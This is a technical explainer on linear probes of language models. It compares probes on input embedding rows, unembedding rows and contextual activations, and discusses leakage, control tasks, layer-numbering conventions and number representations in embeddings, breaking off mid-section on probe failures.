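# Probing input embeddings, unembedding matrices and contextual layers of language models

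## Where in a language model can a concept be probed?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token as a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Researchers often want to know whether these vectors carry information about a concept, such as whether a noun names a garment or which country a city lies in. They usually test this with a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on labeled vectors from the model to predict their labels. If the classifier also labels new vectors correctly, a weighted sum of a vector's entries is enough to recover the concept.

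A probe can use vectors from three places in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The input embedding matrix is a learned table with one vector per vocabulary token, where the model looks up each token before any layer runs. The unembedding matrix is a table of the same shape that the model uses after the last layer to score each candidate for the next token. The layers in between compute contextual activations, which are vectors for a token at its position in a particular text and change when the text changes. A concept can be present in one of these places and missing from another, mostly because of what happens to a token as it passes through the model.

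### From token to prediction

The example here is the text "She filed a suit", processed by a decoder model, the GPT-like kind that works from left to right. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole computation, and the account below follows it in simpler notation.

Let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ the width of the model, that is, the length of its vectors. The input embedding matrix $E$ has $V$ rows and $d$ columns. A tokeniser replaces "suit" with its index in the vocabulary, and the model copies out the row of $E$ with that index. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $h_i^l$ the vector at that position after $l$ layers, then

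$$h_i^0 = E_{t_i}.$$

GPT-2 and BERT also add a position vector at this point, while most newer models handle position inside attention. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 entries and, for the 31-billion-parameter model, 1,410 million embedding parameters, so each row of the embedding matrix has roughly 5,400 numbers.

Next come $L$ transformer blocks. Each has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to the vector that is already there:

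$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this running sum. The attention term $a_i^l$ is built from a weighted sum over the vectors at positions up to and including $i$. The feed-forward term $f_i^l$ depends only on the vector at position $i$, so other words can affect the vector for "suit" only through attention. If the activation at "suit" comes to reflect a legal meaning, attention has brought in information from "filed".

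In a decoder, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. "The suit went to court" and "The suit went to the cleaner's" both begin with "The suit", so the activations at "suit" are the same in every layer, and no probe at that position can tell the two meanings apart. The difference can only appear at later tokens. BERT, an encoder model that Google released in 2018, reads the text on both sides of a word, so its activations at "suit" can differ between the two sentences.

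After the last block the model normalises the vector. In the common variant, RMSNorm, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Ferrando and colleagues leave this step out of their formula for the output, but it sits between the last block and the unembedding matrix in practice. Write $U$ for the unembedding matrix, again with one row of length $d$ per token (many papers write it transposed). The score, or logit, of a candidate token $v$ is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

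$$P(t_{i+1}=v \mid t_1,\dots,t_i) = \frac{\exp\big(U_v \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_i^L)\big)}{\sum_{w=1}^{V} \exp\big(U_w \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_i^L)\big)}.$$

Some models adjust the logits before the softmax. According to Facebook Research's documentation of its Gemma 4 implementation, the model soft-caps the logits at 30, which compresses large scores without changing their order.

Position matters here as well. The final activation at "suit" is used to score candidates for the next token, perhaps "against". The row of $U$ for "suit" matters mainly one position earlier, at "a", where "suit" is one of the candidates. The model thus uses a token's row in $E$ when the token has occurred, and its row in $U$ when the token might occur next. Despite the name, unembedding does not undo embedding. Elhage and colleagues show this with a model that has no blocks, whose output is the product of the two matrices.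 That product can at best approximate how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

Some models nonetheless have tied weights, meaning that they use a single matrix for both jobs ($U = E$). Models with untied weights learn two separate matrices. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that Qwen3 models have tied weights up to 4 billion parameters and untied weights from 8 billion, whereas Gemma 4 models have tied weights at every size. They found that the shared matrix resembles an output matrix more than an input one.

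Some models now look up stored vectors in later layers as well as at the input. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, each layer has its own small table of token vectors. In the smaller of the two, these tables hold 2,340 million parameters in total, compared with 400 million in the main embedding table. DeepSeek's *Engram* design, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), uses the last few tokens as a key to fetch stored vectors and adds them to the residual stream partway up the model. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies two models of this type. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the tables in blocks 2 and 15, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has them only in block 2. Zeroing the tables in the DeepSeek model lowered its score by 36.8 points on PopQA, a test of facts about obscure entities.

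The tokens alone determine which rows the model fetches, but a gate computed from the current activation sets how strongly they are weighted. For one row that the DeepSeek model fetches at "a good", the sum of the squared gate values was more than fifty times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". In these models, a concept that is absent from $E$ but present after block 2 may therefore have come from a second table, rather than from computation over the context as one would ordinarily conclude. Both models also split the residual stream into four parallel branches, so "the activation at layer $l$" is ambiguous unless the branch is specified.

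### The linear probe

Let $x$ be any vector of length $d$: a row of $E$, a row of $U$, or an activation $h_i^l$. A linear probe for a concept with $K$ possible labels computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b),$$

where $W$ is a matrix with $K$ rows and $b$ a vector of $K$ offsets. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the same form. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ and leaves the language model alone. For a yes-or-no concept it comes down to one direction $w$ and a threshold: the probe answers "garment" when $w \cdot x + b > 0$. For a quantity such as a year, the researcher drops the softmax and fits a regression.

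A concept is linearly decodable from a set of vectors if some probe of this form predicts it well on examples outside its training data. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise definition, relative to a model, a location in it, a feature and a distribution of inputs. The feature is linearly represented at that location if there exist $W$ and $b$ whose expected error on the distribution stays below a chosen tolerance. The answer may change if any of these four changes. The survey's best example is a small GPT that other researchers had trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether the stone was the current player's or the opponent's reached 99% in a middle layer. A negative result therefore counts only against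 one labelling of the concept at one location.

Positive results can also mislead, because a probe can score well by memorising which word is which. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out this problem. The standard check is a control task, in which the probe has to learn random labels for the same words.

### Decodable does not mean used

Even if the probe passes such checks, the model may not use what the probe found. The researcher chose the labels and fitted $W$ to them without involving the model's later layers or its output. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (the input produces vectors from which the concept can be decoded) from its use (the output depends on that part of the vectors). Probing can provide evidence of formation, but testing use requires an intervention, such as removing the direction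 $w$ from the activations and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran this test in a very clean setting. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the model has to close each bracket with its matching type. An obvious variable to probe for is depth, the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in "([{}])". On the harder versions of the task, probes recovered depth from the activations with a correlation of about 0.67, but removing the depth directions did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket back to its opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one.

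Even here, calling the directions "unused" would be slightly too strong, because further experiments inside the attention calculation found that they play some part in determining where attention goes. The removal test shows that the model can do without them in the residual stream, but only for tiny models on a task that depends entirely on finding one matching token.

Probes can also fail to decode information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for patches containing an object influenced the predicted count, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the vectors for those patches, but these vectors no longer influenced the prediction.

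The same caution applies to the two matrices. The model may not use information that is decodable from the row for "suit" in $E$, even though all processing of "suit" starts from that row. The weights of the first block may multiply the direction that encodes this information by something close to zero.

### "Suit" with and without context

Word2vec and GloVe, which predate transformers, compute one vector per word from the words that appear near it in a large corpus. These vectors are static, meaning that a word has the same vector wherever it appears. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives the example of "sharp", whose static vector is no closer to "ache" in "a sharp pain" than in "a sharp suit". The rows of $E$ are static in the same sense, even though the model's activations are contextual.

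In a static embedding space, "suit" has a single vector that combines its legal and clothing senses with the verb "to suit". *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) lists the word's nearest neighbours in two such spaces. In GloVe they are "suits", "lawsuit", "filed", "lawsuits", "sued", "complaint" and "jacket". In BERT's input embedding matrix they are "suits", "suited", "lawsuit", the word fragment "##suit", "lawsuits", "slacks" and "47th", which has no obvious connection to "suit".

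A list of nearest neighbours reflects overall closeness, so a probe could still find a garment direction in a vector whose closest neighbours are mostly legal terms. But the input matrix has only one vector for "suit", so $w \cdot x + b$ has a single value and the probe must give the same answer for a suit in court and a suit on a hanger. After some layers, the two occurrences have different vectors and can get different answers. Zhao and colleagues found that BERT's later layers support this kind of separation across 34 semantic classes. Depth alone does not produce it, since all layers did about equally badly when they fed BERT a word without context.

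Unlike the older word vectors, $E$ has rows for tokens, which need not be whole words. In Barenholtz's experiments with the model Pythia-2.8B, 97% of the names of places and historical figures took up more than one token, typically three. For these names, a probe on the embedding-layer vector at the last token uses only the final fragment, so we learn little about the name if the probe fails.

### Two meanings of "layer 0"

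Papers differ in how they number layers. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), where the probes predict how many tokens a model has yet to write, layer 0 is the embedding output and layer $L$ is the final hidden state. Barenholtz counts the same way. Zhao and colleagues number BERT's twelve blocks from 0 to 11, so their layer 0 already includes attention, and they give the embedding lookup a separate name. Sharma and colleagues use both conventions, numbering their two attention layers 0 and 1 but calling the residual stream they probe "layer 2".

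Which vectors a study calls "layer 0" affects how its results should be read. When Zhao and colleagues averaged each word's layer-0 vectors over many sentences, probes on the averages clearly beat probes on the plain lookup vectors, so the two kinds of vector that might be called "layer 0" give different results even in the same model. *How Much is Left?* infers from its poor layer-0 score that the remaining length is not a property of the current token in isolation, which follows only because layer 0 in that paper comes before any attention. Below, "embedding layer" means the looked-up vectors $h^0$ before the first block, and "layer $l$" means the output of the $l$-th block, unless a study's own numbering is at issue.

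## How does a probe on a matrix differ from a probe on activations?

A linear probe has the same form whether its inputs are matrix rows or activations, but the two experiments use different datasets. To probe a matrix, the researcher labels a list of tokens and looks up the row for each one. To probe activations, the researcher runs the model on a corpus and collects a vector each time a word of interest occurs. The word "suit" contributes one example to the first dataset and perhaps several hundred to the second.

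The labels can differ too. A word-level label applies to a word in every context. If the label marks whether a word can name a garment, "suit" always gets a yes. An occurrence-level label applies to one use of the word, so "suit" gets a yes in "he wore a suit" and a no in "she filed a suit". A probe on activations can use either kind of label. A matrix row is the same for every use of a word, so a probe on the matrix is suited only to word-level labels, and ambiguous words limit the score it can reach on occurrence-level ones.

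| | Probe on a matrix | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| One example | one row, for one token | one occurrence of a word in a text |
| Label | word-level | word-level or occurrence-level |
| Number of examples | at most the vocabulary size $V$ | as many as the corpus supplies |
| Weight of a common word | the same as a rare word | grows with its frequency |
| Effect of a random split | separates tokens, but not variants of a word | puts the same word in training and test |

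The dataset matters even when the vectors are identical. In a model that adds no position vector, the embedding layer's activations are rows of $E$, but a probe trained on a corpus uses each row as often as its token appears there. Frequent words dominate the score, and copies of the same vector with the same word-level label end up in both the training and test data. The probe can therefore do very well on the corpus and badly on unseen rows of the same matrix.

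### Holding out words

A matrix probe can be tested on near-copies of its training words, even though each token has only one row. For example, "suit", "Suit", "suits" and "suit" with a leading space can all be separate tokens, with similar vectors and, for most concepts, the same label.

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) measured how much similarity between training and test tokens affects a probe's score. They trained a small network to spell tokens from their embedding rows alone, using 32,000 tokens for training and 1,000 for testing. With a random split, the network spelled 32.9% of GPT2-Medium's test tokens exactly. When they removed from the training data the 20 nearest neighbours of every test token and any token with the same lemma (dictionary form), the score fell to 16.5%.

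In a second experiment, on whole words only, the choice of split changed which of two models scored higher. With a random split, the network spelled 43.0% of words from their RoBERTa-Base vectors and 28.2% from those of CharacterBERT, a model that builds its word vectors from letters. With the stricter split, the scores were 9.9% for RoBERTa-Base and 12.9% for CharacterBERT.

Some of the drop may occur because the neighbour filter also removes related words that are not variants of the test word but could have taught the probe something general. Spelling is also unusually prone to leakage, because "dog" shares most of its letters with "dogs". Still, a garment probe trained on "Suit" needs to learn almost nothing more to classify "suit". Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, avoided the problem by keeping all tokens with the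 same lemma on the same side of the train-test split.

Neither study used a linear probe. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) switched to a small neural network because a linear classifier could not extract letters from the embeddings. Comparing a nonlinear probe on one target with a linear probe on another would also be misleading, because the probes differ as well as the targets.

The leak is larger for activations. A random split of sentences puts some occurrences of "suit" in training and others in test, so the probe can learn to recognise "suit" and repeat its label. With word-level labels, the probe can score perfectly on familiar words without learning any general notion of a garment. Holding out every occurrence of a word, along with its variants, fixes this. A good score then means that the probe's direction generalises to new words, which is also what a matrix probe tests.

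### Which vector to read

Many words consist of several tokens, and researchers often use the vector at the last one. Li and Subramani did this in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which probed 25 models for a word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. In Russian, their linear probes for dictionary form scored 0.315 at 0% depth in all four Qwen2.5 models they tested. The models differ in size but share a tokeniser, so this score probably reflects only the final fragment of each word, which is often an ending that many words share. At 25% depth, the scores were between 0.89 and 0.96.

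Much of this jump must come from attention bringing the word's other fragments to its last token, which needs no context from the rest of the sentence. Using only single-token words would have made the comparison fair to the embedding layer, but those words are mostly common, so we could conclude little about rare words and names.

A study of ambiguous words in a decoder also needs sentences where the clue comes before the word. The vector at a later token would reflect more of the sentence, but it would also represent other words.

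Sometimes the label belongs to a whole passage, and the researcher has to turn many token vectors into one. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, compared two ways of doing this for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took sentences from old books and had GPT-4o write two passages based on each, one that implied the concept and one that did not. In one pair for ambition, a character in one passage aims to reach a million followers, while a character in the other needs the followers to see something. GPT-4o then relabelled every passage, and the team kept only pairs whose labels differed. They also dropped pairs containing the concept's word stems, such as "ambit" and "aspir". This left between 8,296 and 15,350 passages per concept. The team trained linear probes on every layer of seven models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5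 families.

In the embedding layer of Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token's vector detected ambition with about 50% accuracy, which is chance. A probe on the average of all the token vectors in the passage reached 87%.

Both numbers are correct. The last token is usually a full stop, and before the first block its vector is the same in every passage, so no probe could do better than guess. The 50% comes from probing punctuation, so it isn't evidence either way about whether the row for "aim" carries information about ambition.

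The average includes every word in the passage but ignores their order. For a probe with direction $w$ and offset $b$,

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_{t_i}\Big) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(w \cdot E_{t_i}\big) + b.$$

Each token thus has a fixed score, $w \cdot E_t$, and the passage's score is the mean of its tokens' scores. The 87% shows that the vocabulary of these passages is usually enough to identify the concept, even without the obvious stems. A probe trained on single rows with word-level labels might still fail, because averaging can combine many cues that are too weak to be useful individually.

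The choice between these two vectors also affects how much the later layers seem to contribute. When the probe reads the last token, its accuracy on ambition rises from about 50% in the embedding layer to 81% after the first block and 91% after the fifteenth. A probe on the average of context-free vectors is more accurate than the last-token probe after the first block, and only four points less accurate than the one after the fifteenth. Most of the rise could therefore come from attention carrying information about earlier words to the full stop, rather than from the layers creating the concept. Comparing against such an average is a useful check on claims about hidden layers.

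Averaging failed on longer texts. For each concept, the team generated 50 stories of 32 sentences, with only two sentences in each story implying the concept. At layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the output of the last-token probe rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. A probe on the running average of all vectors so far did not show this pattern, because the unrelated words outweighed the relevant ones. Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that the model does more than pool words. That is very likely true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because an average over the whole story so far is bound to react slowly. Averaging the embedding vectors of only the current sentence would have been a fairer comparison.

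### Probe size, scale and frequency

A linear probe on vectors of length $d$ can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to $d+1$ training points, provided the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). A probe trained on 2,000 nouns, each represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers, can therefore fit random labels without an error. Its training accuracy is then meaningless, whether the vectors come from a matrix or from activations.

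The effect of this spare capacity on the test score depends on how the data is split. If the test words are new, as in a well-designed matrix experiment, memorising the training words doesn't help, and overfitting tends to lower the score. If the same words occur in both the training and test sets, as in a random split of a corpus, memorising them raises the score. An oversized probe can therefore make activations look better than the matrix when the only difference is in how the data is split.

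Overfitting can also distort comparisons between layers. Abdelwahab and colleagues varied the size of their probes by first compressing the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. For the concept of democracy in Llama-3-8B, they had roughly 7,200 training passages, fewer than two per parameter of the full 4,096-parameter probe. That probe scored 79% after the first block and 95% after the last, a gap of 16 points. With 80 parameters, the scores were 88% and 92%, a gap of 4 points.

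A penalty on large weights is the more common way to restrain a probe, but the same penalty does not have the same effect on every target. Li and Subramani used ridge regression, where $X$ holds the vectors, $Y$ the labels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

Multiplying every vector by $c$ has the same effect on the predictions as dividing the penalty $\lambda$ by $c^2$. $\lambda$ was 0.01 throughout, but the largest activation values were around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A fixed $\lambda$ can therefore restrain a probe on small vectors much more than one on large vectors. The formula also has no offset, so a mean that all the vectors share can affect the fit unless the researcher subtracts it first.

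Subtracting the mean and dividing by one overall scale factor is fairly harmless, but rescaling every vector to length one removes information. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, replaced the directions of averaged GloVe vectors with random ones but kept their lengths. A probe could still predict sentence length slightly better than chance, scoring 0.548 where guessing scores 0.5. The effect is small, but the lengths of many word vectors also correlate with word frequency. A probe might use this if, say, the garment words on the list are rarer than the others.

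Frequency also affects the score, because each word counts once in a matrix experiment, whereas an ordinary corpus score mostly reflects common words. Li and Subramani found that rare dictionary forms and rare inflections caused most of their probes' errors. Kaushal and Mahowald found no such penalty when they probed GPT-J's embedding matrix for letters, and if anything rare tokens were slightly easier. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results show that a correction for frequency can't assume common words always do better. It is safer to average the score within each word first and then across words.

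### Control tasks

How much of a probe's score comes from memorising words? Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 model built on recurrent networks, and trained probes to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it that tag wherever it occurred. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined

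$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Their linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but memorised much more of the control task. Li and Subramani found the same general pattern in newer models. Even the linear probe memorised random tags for most of the words, which shows how badly a random split of sentences leaks word identities from the training set into the test set.

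*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to choose probe settings. Limiting their linear probe's matrix to rank 10 raised selectivity to 33.0 points with almost no loss of accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the vectors, and argues that this measure needs no such tuning.

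Selectivity is harder to interpret when it differs between layers. In Llama-3-8B, Li and Subramani's linear probes predicted inflection with an accuracy of 0.912 at 0% depth and 0.971 at 25% depth, while selectivity rose from 0.041 to 0.516. Control accuracy must therefore have fallen from 0.871 to 0.455, so most of the rise in selectivity comes from words becoming harder to recognise.

Hewitt and Liang had seen a milder version of this in ELMo, where the second layer had slightly lower accuracy than the first but higher selectivity. They suggested that word identity was less accessible in the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) notes that a control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe, since the vectors may carry the word identities that the control task requires. Low selectivity is therefore expected in the embedding layer, where the vectors identify each token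 exactly. Only a test on held-out words can show whether these vectors also encode inflection in a form that carries over to new words.

Wider models also tended to have lower selectivity. At 0% depth, selectivity for inflection was 0.348 in BERT-Base, which has vectors of 768 numbers, and 0.041 in Llama-3-8B, which has vectors of 4,096. This would fit the pattern expected if longer vectors make it easier for a linear probe to memorise.

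*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control labels cannot vary with context. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The control therefore suits word-level labels but is a poor match for labels that depend on the occurrence.

The standard control task doesn't work on matrix rows. Hewitt and Liang point out that the highest possible control score is the share of test examples whose word also appears in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. When every test token is new, that share is zero, so the control score will be near chance however much the probe can memorise, and selectivity will only measure how far accuracy is above chance. Three changes make the control task informative again.

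The simplest control is to replace the rows with random vectors and keep the real labels. Kaushal and Mahowald did this for GPT-J, where the probe for letters had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 93.7 on the real rows and 48.4 on random ones. They also trained a probe to decide whether one token is part of another, as "ome" is part of "some". Random vectors still scored 70.0 on this task, well above the chance level of about 50, because strings like "en" are part of so many tokens that a probe can learn to predict "yes" for them. The real rows' score of 86.6 should therefore be compared with 70.0 rather than with chance.

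A researcher can also assign random labels to word families, so that "suit", "Suit" and "suits" all get the same label. If a probe predicts these labels on test tokens better than chance, variants of the same word have ended up in both the training and test sets.

The remaining control deals with a known confounder such as frequency. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for the position in a model's written reasoning from which each hidden state was taken, because earlier positions succeeded more often. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The control probes used the same data folds and penalty as the real ones. For a matrix, frequency bands can replace positions. If the real probe does no better than one trained and tested on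 labels shuffled within each band, it has found little beyond frequency.

A control with random labels measures memorisation only if the test labels follow the same random rule as the training labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues also randomised their training labels, but they tested the resulting probes on the original labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Any probe would score about that, however much it had memorised, because random training labels carry no information about the original ones. The result rules out some errors in the procedure, but it does not measure memorisation.

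### A protocol for comparing the three targets

These precautions fit into one procedure for a concept with word-level labels:

1. Choose words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, all in the same written form, such as lower case with a leading space. Match the positive and negative words on frequency.
2. Group the words by lemma and assign whole groups to training, validation or test. Use the same assignment for $E$, for $U$ and for every layer.
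3. Take one vector per word from each target: its row of $E$, its row of $U$, and its activation in one randomly chosen sentence. This gives every target the same number of examples and every word the same weight. Repeat with other sentences, so that the result for activations does not depend on one draw.
4. For each target, subtract the training mean and divide by a single scale factor computed on the training words. Run the experiment again with all vectors at length one. If the score changes, vector length may carry some of the information.
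5. Use a linear probe throughout and choose the penalty separately for each target, on the validation words and from the same wide range of values.
6. Run the controls with random vectors, with random labels per lemma and with labels shuffled within frequency bands. Give each control probe the same split and penalty as the real probe.
7. Repeat everything over several splits of the words, and report the difference between targets on the same test words with a confidence interval. Retraining on one split with new random seeds is not enough, because it misses the uncertainty that comes from the choice of words.

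When each occurrence of a word has its own label, the activation dataset needs many sentences per word, including both uses of ambiguous words. The split by lemma stays the same. To include rows of $E$ in this comparison, the researcher can repeat each row for every occurrence of its word.

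## What can a probe find in the input embedding matrix?

The input embedding matrix suits word-level labels because the token "417" always stands for the same number, and "suit" always has the same four letters. Researchers have also probed input embeddings for semantic classes and for place and time. But numbers and letters have exact labels, which makes it easier to tell whether the vectors or the probe caused a failure.

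### Reading a number from its row

Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so each has exactly one row for 417. An ordinary classifier with a thousand classes cannot learn to identify a held-out number, because it learns the weights for each class from examples of that class. If the only row for 417 is in the test set, the class "417" has no training examples.

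Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared four probes that can name an integer they have never met in training. Two of them are regressions, whose output the team rounded to the nearest integer:

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = a \cdot x + b, \qquad f_{\mathrm{log}}(x) = \exp(a \cdot x + b) - 1.$$

The linear version works if the rows lie in numerical order along some direction, evenly spaced. The logarithmic version allows the spacing to shrink as the numbers grow. The other two probes are classifiers that compute a score for every integer $i$ and pick the highest:

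$$\mathrm{score}_i(x) = (W_{\mathrm{out}}\, s_i) \cdot (W_{\mathrm{in}}\, x).$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ compresses the row to 100 numbers, $s_i$ is a fixed code for the integer $i$, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ maps the code into the same space. The binary probe's code is $i$ written in binary digits. The sinusoidal probe's code lists the values at $i$ of sine and cosine waves with different frequencies. Both probes learn a general correspondence between codes and rows and apply it to the code for 417, rather than learning a separate vector for that number.

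To see why waves might help, suppose that the row for the number $n$ contains the pair $\cos(\omega n)$ and $\sin(\omega n)$ for several frequencies $\omega$. The sinusoidal probe can then give the integer $i$ the score

$$\sum_k \big[\cos(\omega_k i)\cos(\omega_k n) + \sin(\omega_k i)\sin(\omega_k n)\big] = \sum_k \cos\big(\omega_k (i-n)\big).$$

Every term is at its maximum when $i = n$. A wave of period 10 also peaks at every other integer with the same last digit, but waves of other periods do not all peak at those integers, so together the waves identify $n$. A regression has to approximate a straight rising line with the same waves, to within half a unit over a range of a thousand. It may get the rough size of a number right and still miss the exact value nearly every time.

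The sinusoidal probe is still linear in the row, since each score is a weighted sum of the row's entries. It differs from the regression only in how it represents the labels.

Kadlčík and colleagues tested the probes in 20 rounds, holding out a different twentieth of the integers each time. The sinusoidal probe consistently did best and was close to perfect on nearly every model. For the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Accuracy was zero when the team replaced the rows with random vectors or shuffled the real rows among the numbers, so the probe was not supplying the pattern itself. Earlier regression probes had produced outputs that tracked the true value but seldom matched it, and researchers had concluded, wrongly for these models, that language models represent numbers imprecisely.

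Unlike the other models' number rows, those of OLMo 2 32B show little sign of waves, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. Yet this model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, while the smallest OLMo 2 model got 22% and 28% wrong. The probing results are compatible with the rows holding the values in a form that none of the four probes fits, and also with the model's layers working out the value from the token's identity.

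Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the four misread rows in the small Llama model until the probe read them correctly. Errors in additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and errors in multiplications fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. The experiment covered only four tokens, but the change is in the direction one would expect if models use the waves for arithmetic.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, applies the method to hidden layers. They simplified the probe by dropping $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ and learning the frequency, height and phase of each wave directly. They collected activations from six models on ordinary sentences, including medical texts and recipes, and tested the probes on numbers absent from training. Accuracy was over 90% in most cases. Most of the weak results came from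 the first and last layers, where the information about a number is spread over many features.

They also compared the embedding matrices of eight models from the three families. The number rows had the same 63 strongest frequencies in all eight models, whereas random tokens showed no such agreement. The team chose 63 because it was the largest number at which agreement was perfect, which makes the result look slightly stronger. Still, the similarity between the matrices is striking, given that the models were trained separately.

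### Where the circles come from

Waves of period 10 place numbers on a circle, where 7, 17 and 27 share a position. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the conditions under which such circles form. They trained transformers with 300 million parameters only on addition problems, again with one token for each integer from 0 to 999. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and took up to three tokens each. In the other, the two numbers and their sum each fitted into a single token.

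A circular probe trained on the token embeddings projects each embedding onto a circle and predicts the number's last digit from the angle. Its accuracy was 84% after nine-digit training and 11% after three-digit training, compared with 10% for guessing.

The explanation lies in how the tokeniser cuts up long numbers. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching three-digit chunks of the two numbers, the corresponding chunk of the answer is

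$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. When the chunks are 700 and 600, the model has to output "300" and carry the one. Counting wraps around at 1000, and a circle suits that. In the three-digit task the sum never exceeds 999, so nothing wraps around and the task gives the model no reason to prefer a circle. These models have tied weights, so the same rows also score the candidate answers. Some of the pressure towards circles therefore comes from the output side.

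The 84% figure understates how much information the rows contain, because the circular probe has only two dimensions. Ordinary linear classifiers were nearly perfect on the nine-digit models. They stayed near chance on the three-digit models, even though the model from one training run learned to add pairs it had not been trained on. A model can evidently do addition without this structure in its embeddings.

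Training on ordinary text produces the structure too. Fu and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on 10 billion tokens of web text, and linear probes for a number's last digit scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score fell to 29 when they replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other documents, and to chance when they replaced each number with one drawn independently according to the overall frequencies. Most of the information must therefore come from which words and numbers occur together.

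Waves of period 2, 5 and 10 were visible in the embeddings of all these models, including those on which the probe failed. A small example from the paper explains how this can happen. Let each number have a one-dimensional embedding

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor.$$

If $B$ is tiny, the numbers fall into ten separate bands, one for each last digit, and a linear classifier can tell them apart. If $B$ is large, the last digits cycle repeatedly from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, so it does barely better than guessing. The strength of the period-10 wave is the same in both cases because it depends only on $A$. It reflects how far apart the averages of the ten groups are, but the probe works well only if the groups also don't overlap.

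An LSTM, an older recurrent design, trained on the same text had stronger period-10 waves in its embeddings than the transformer, but its probe did no better than chance. A pattern in a plot of the embeddings therefore does not guarantee that a probe will succeed.

### Failures that come from the probe

Fu and colleagues also probed eight released models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, for a number's remainder after division by various divisors. Linear probes were nearly perfect for the divisors 2, 5 and 10 in all eight models. For the divisor 7, the probe on Llama 3.2 1B scored −7, slightly worse than guessing.

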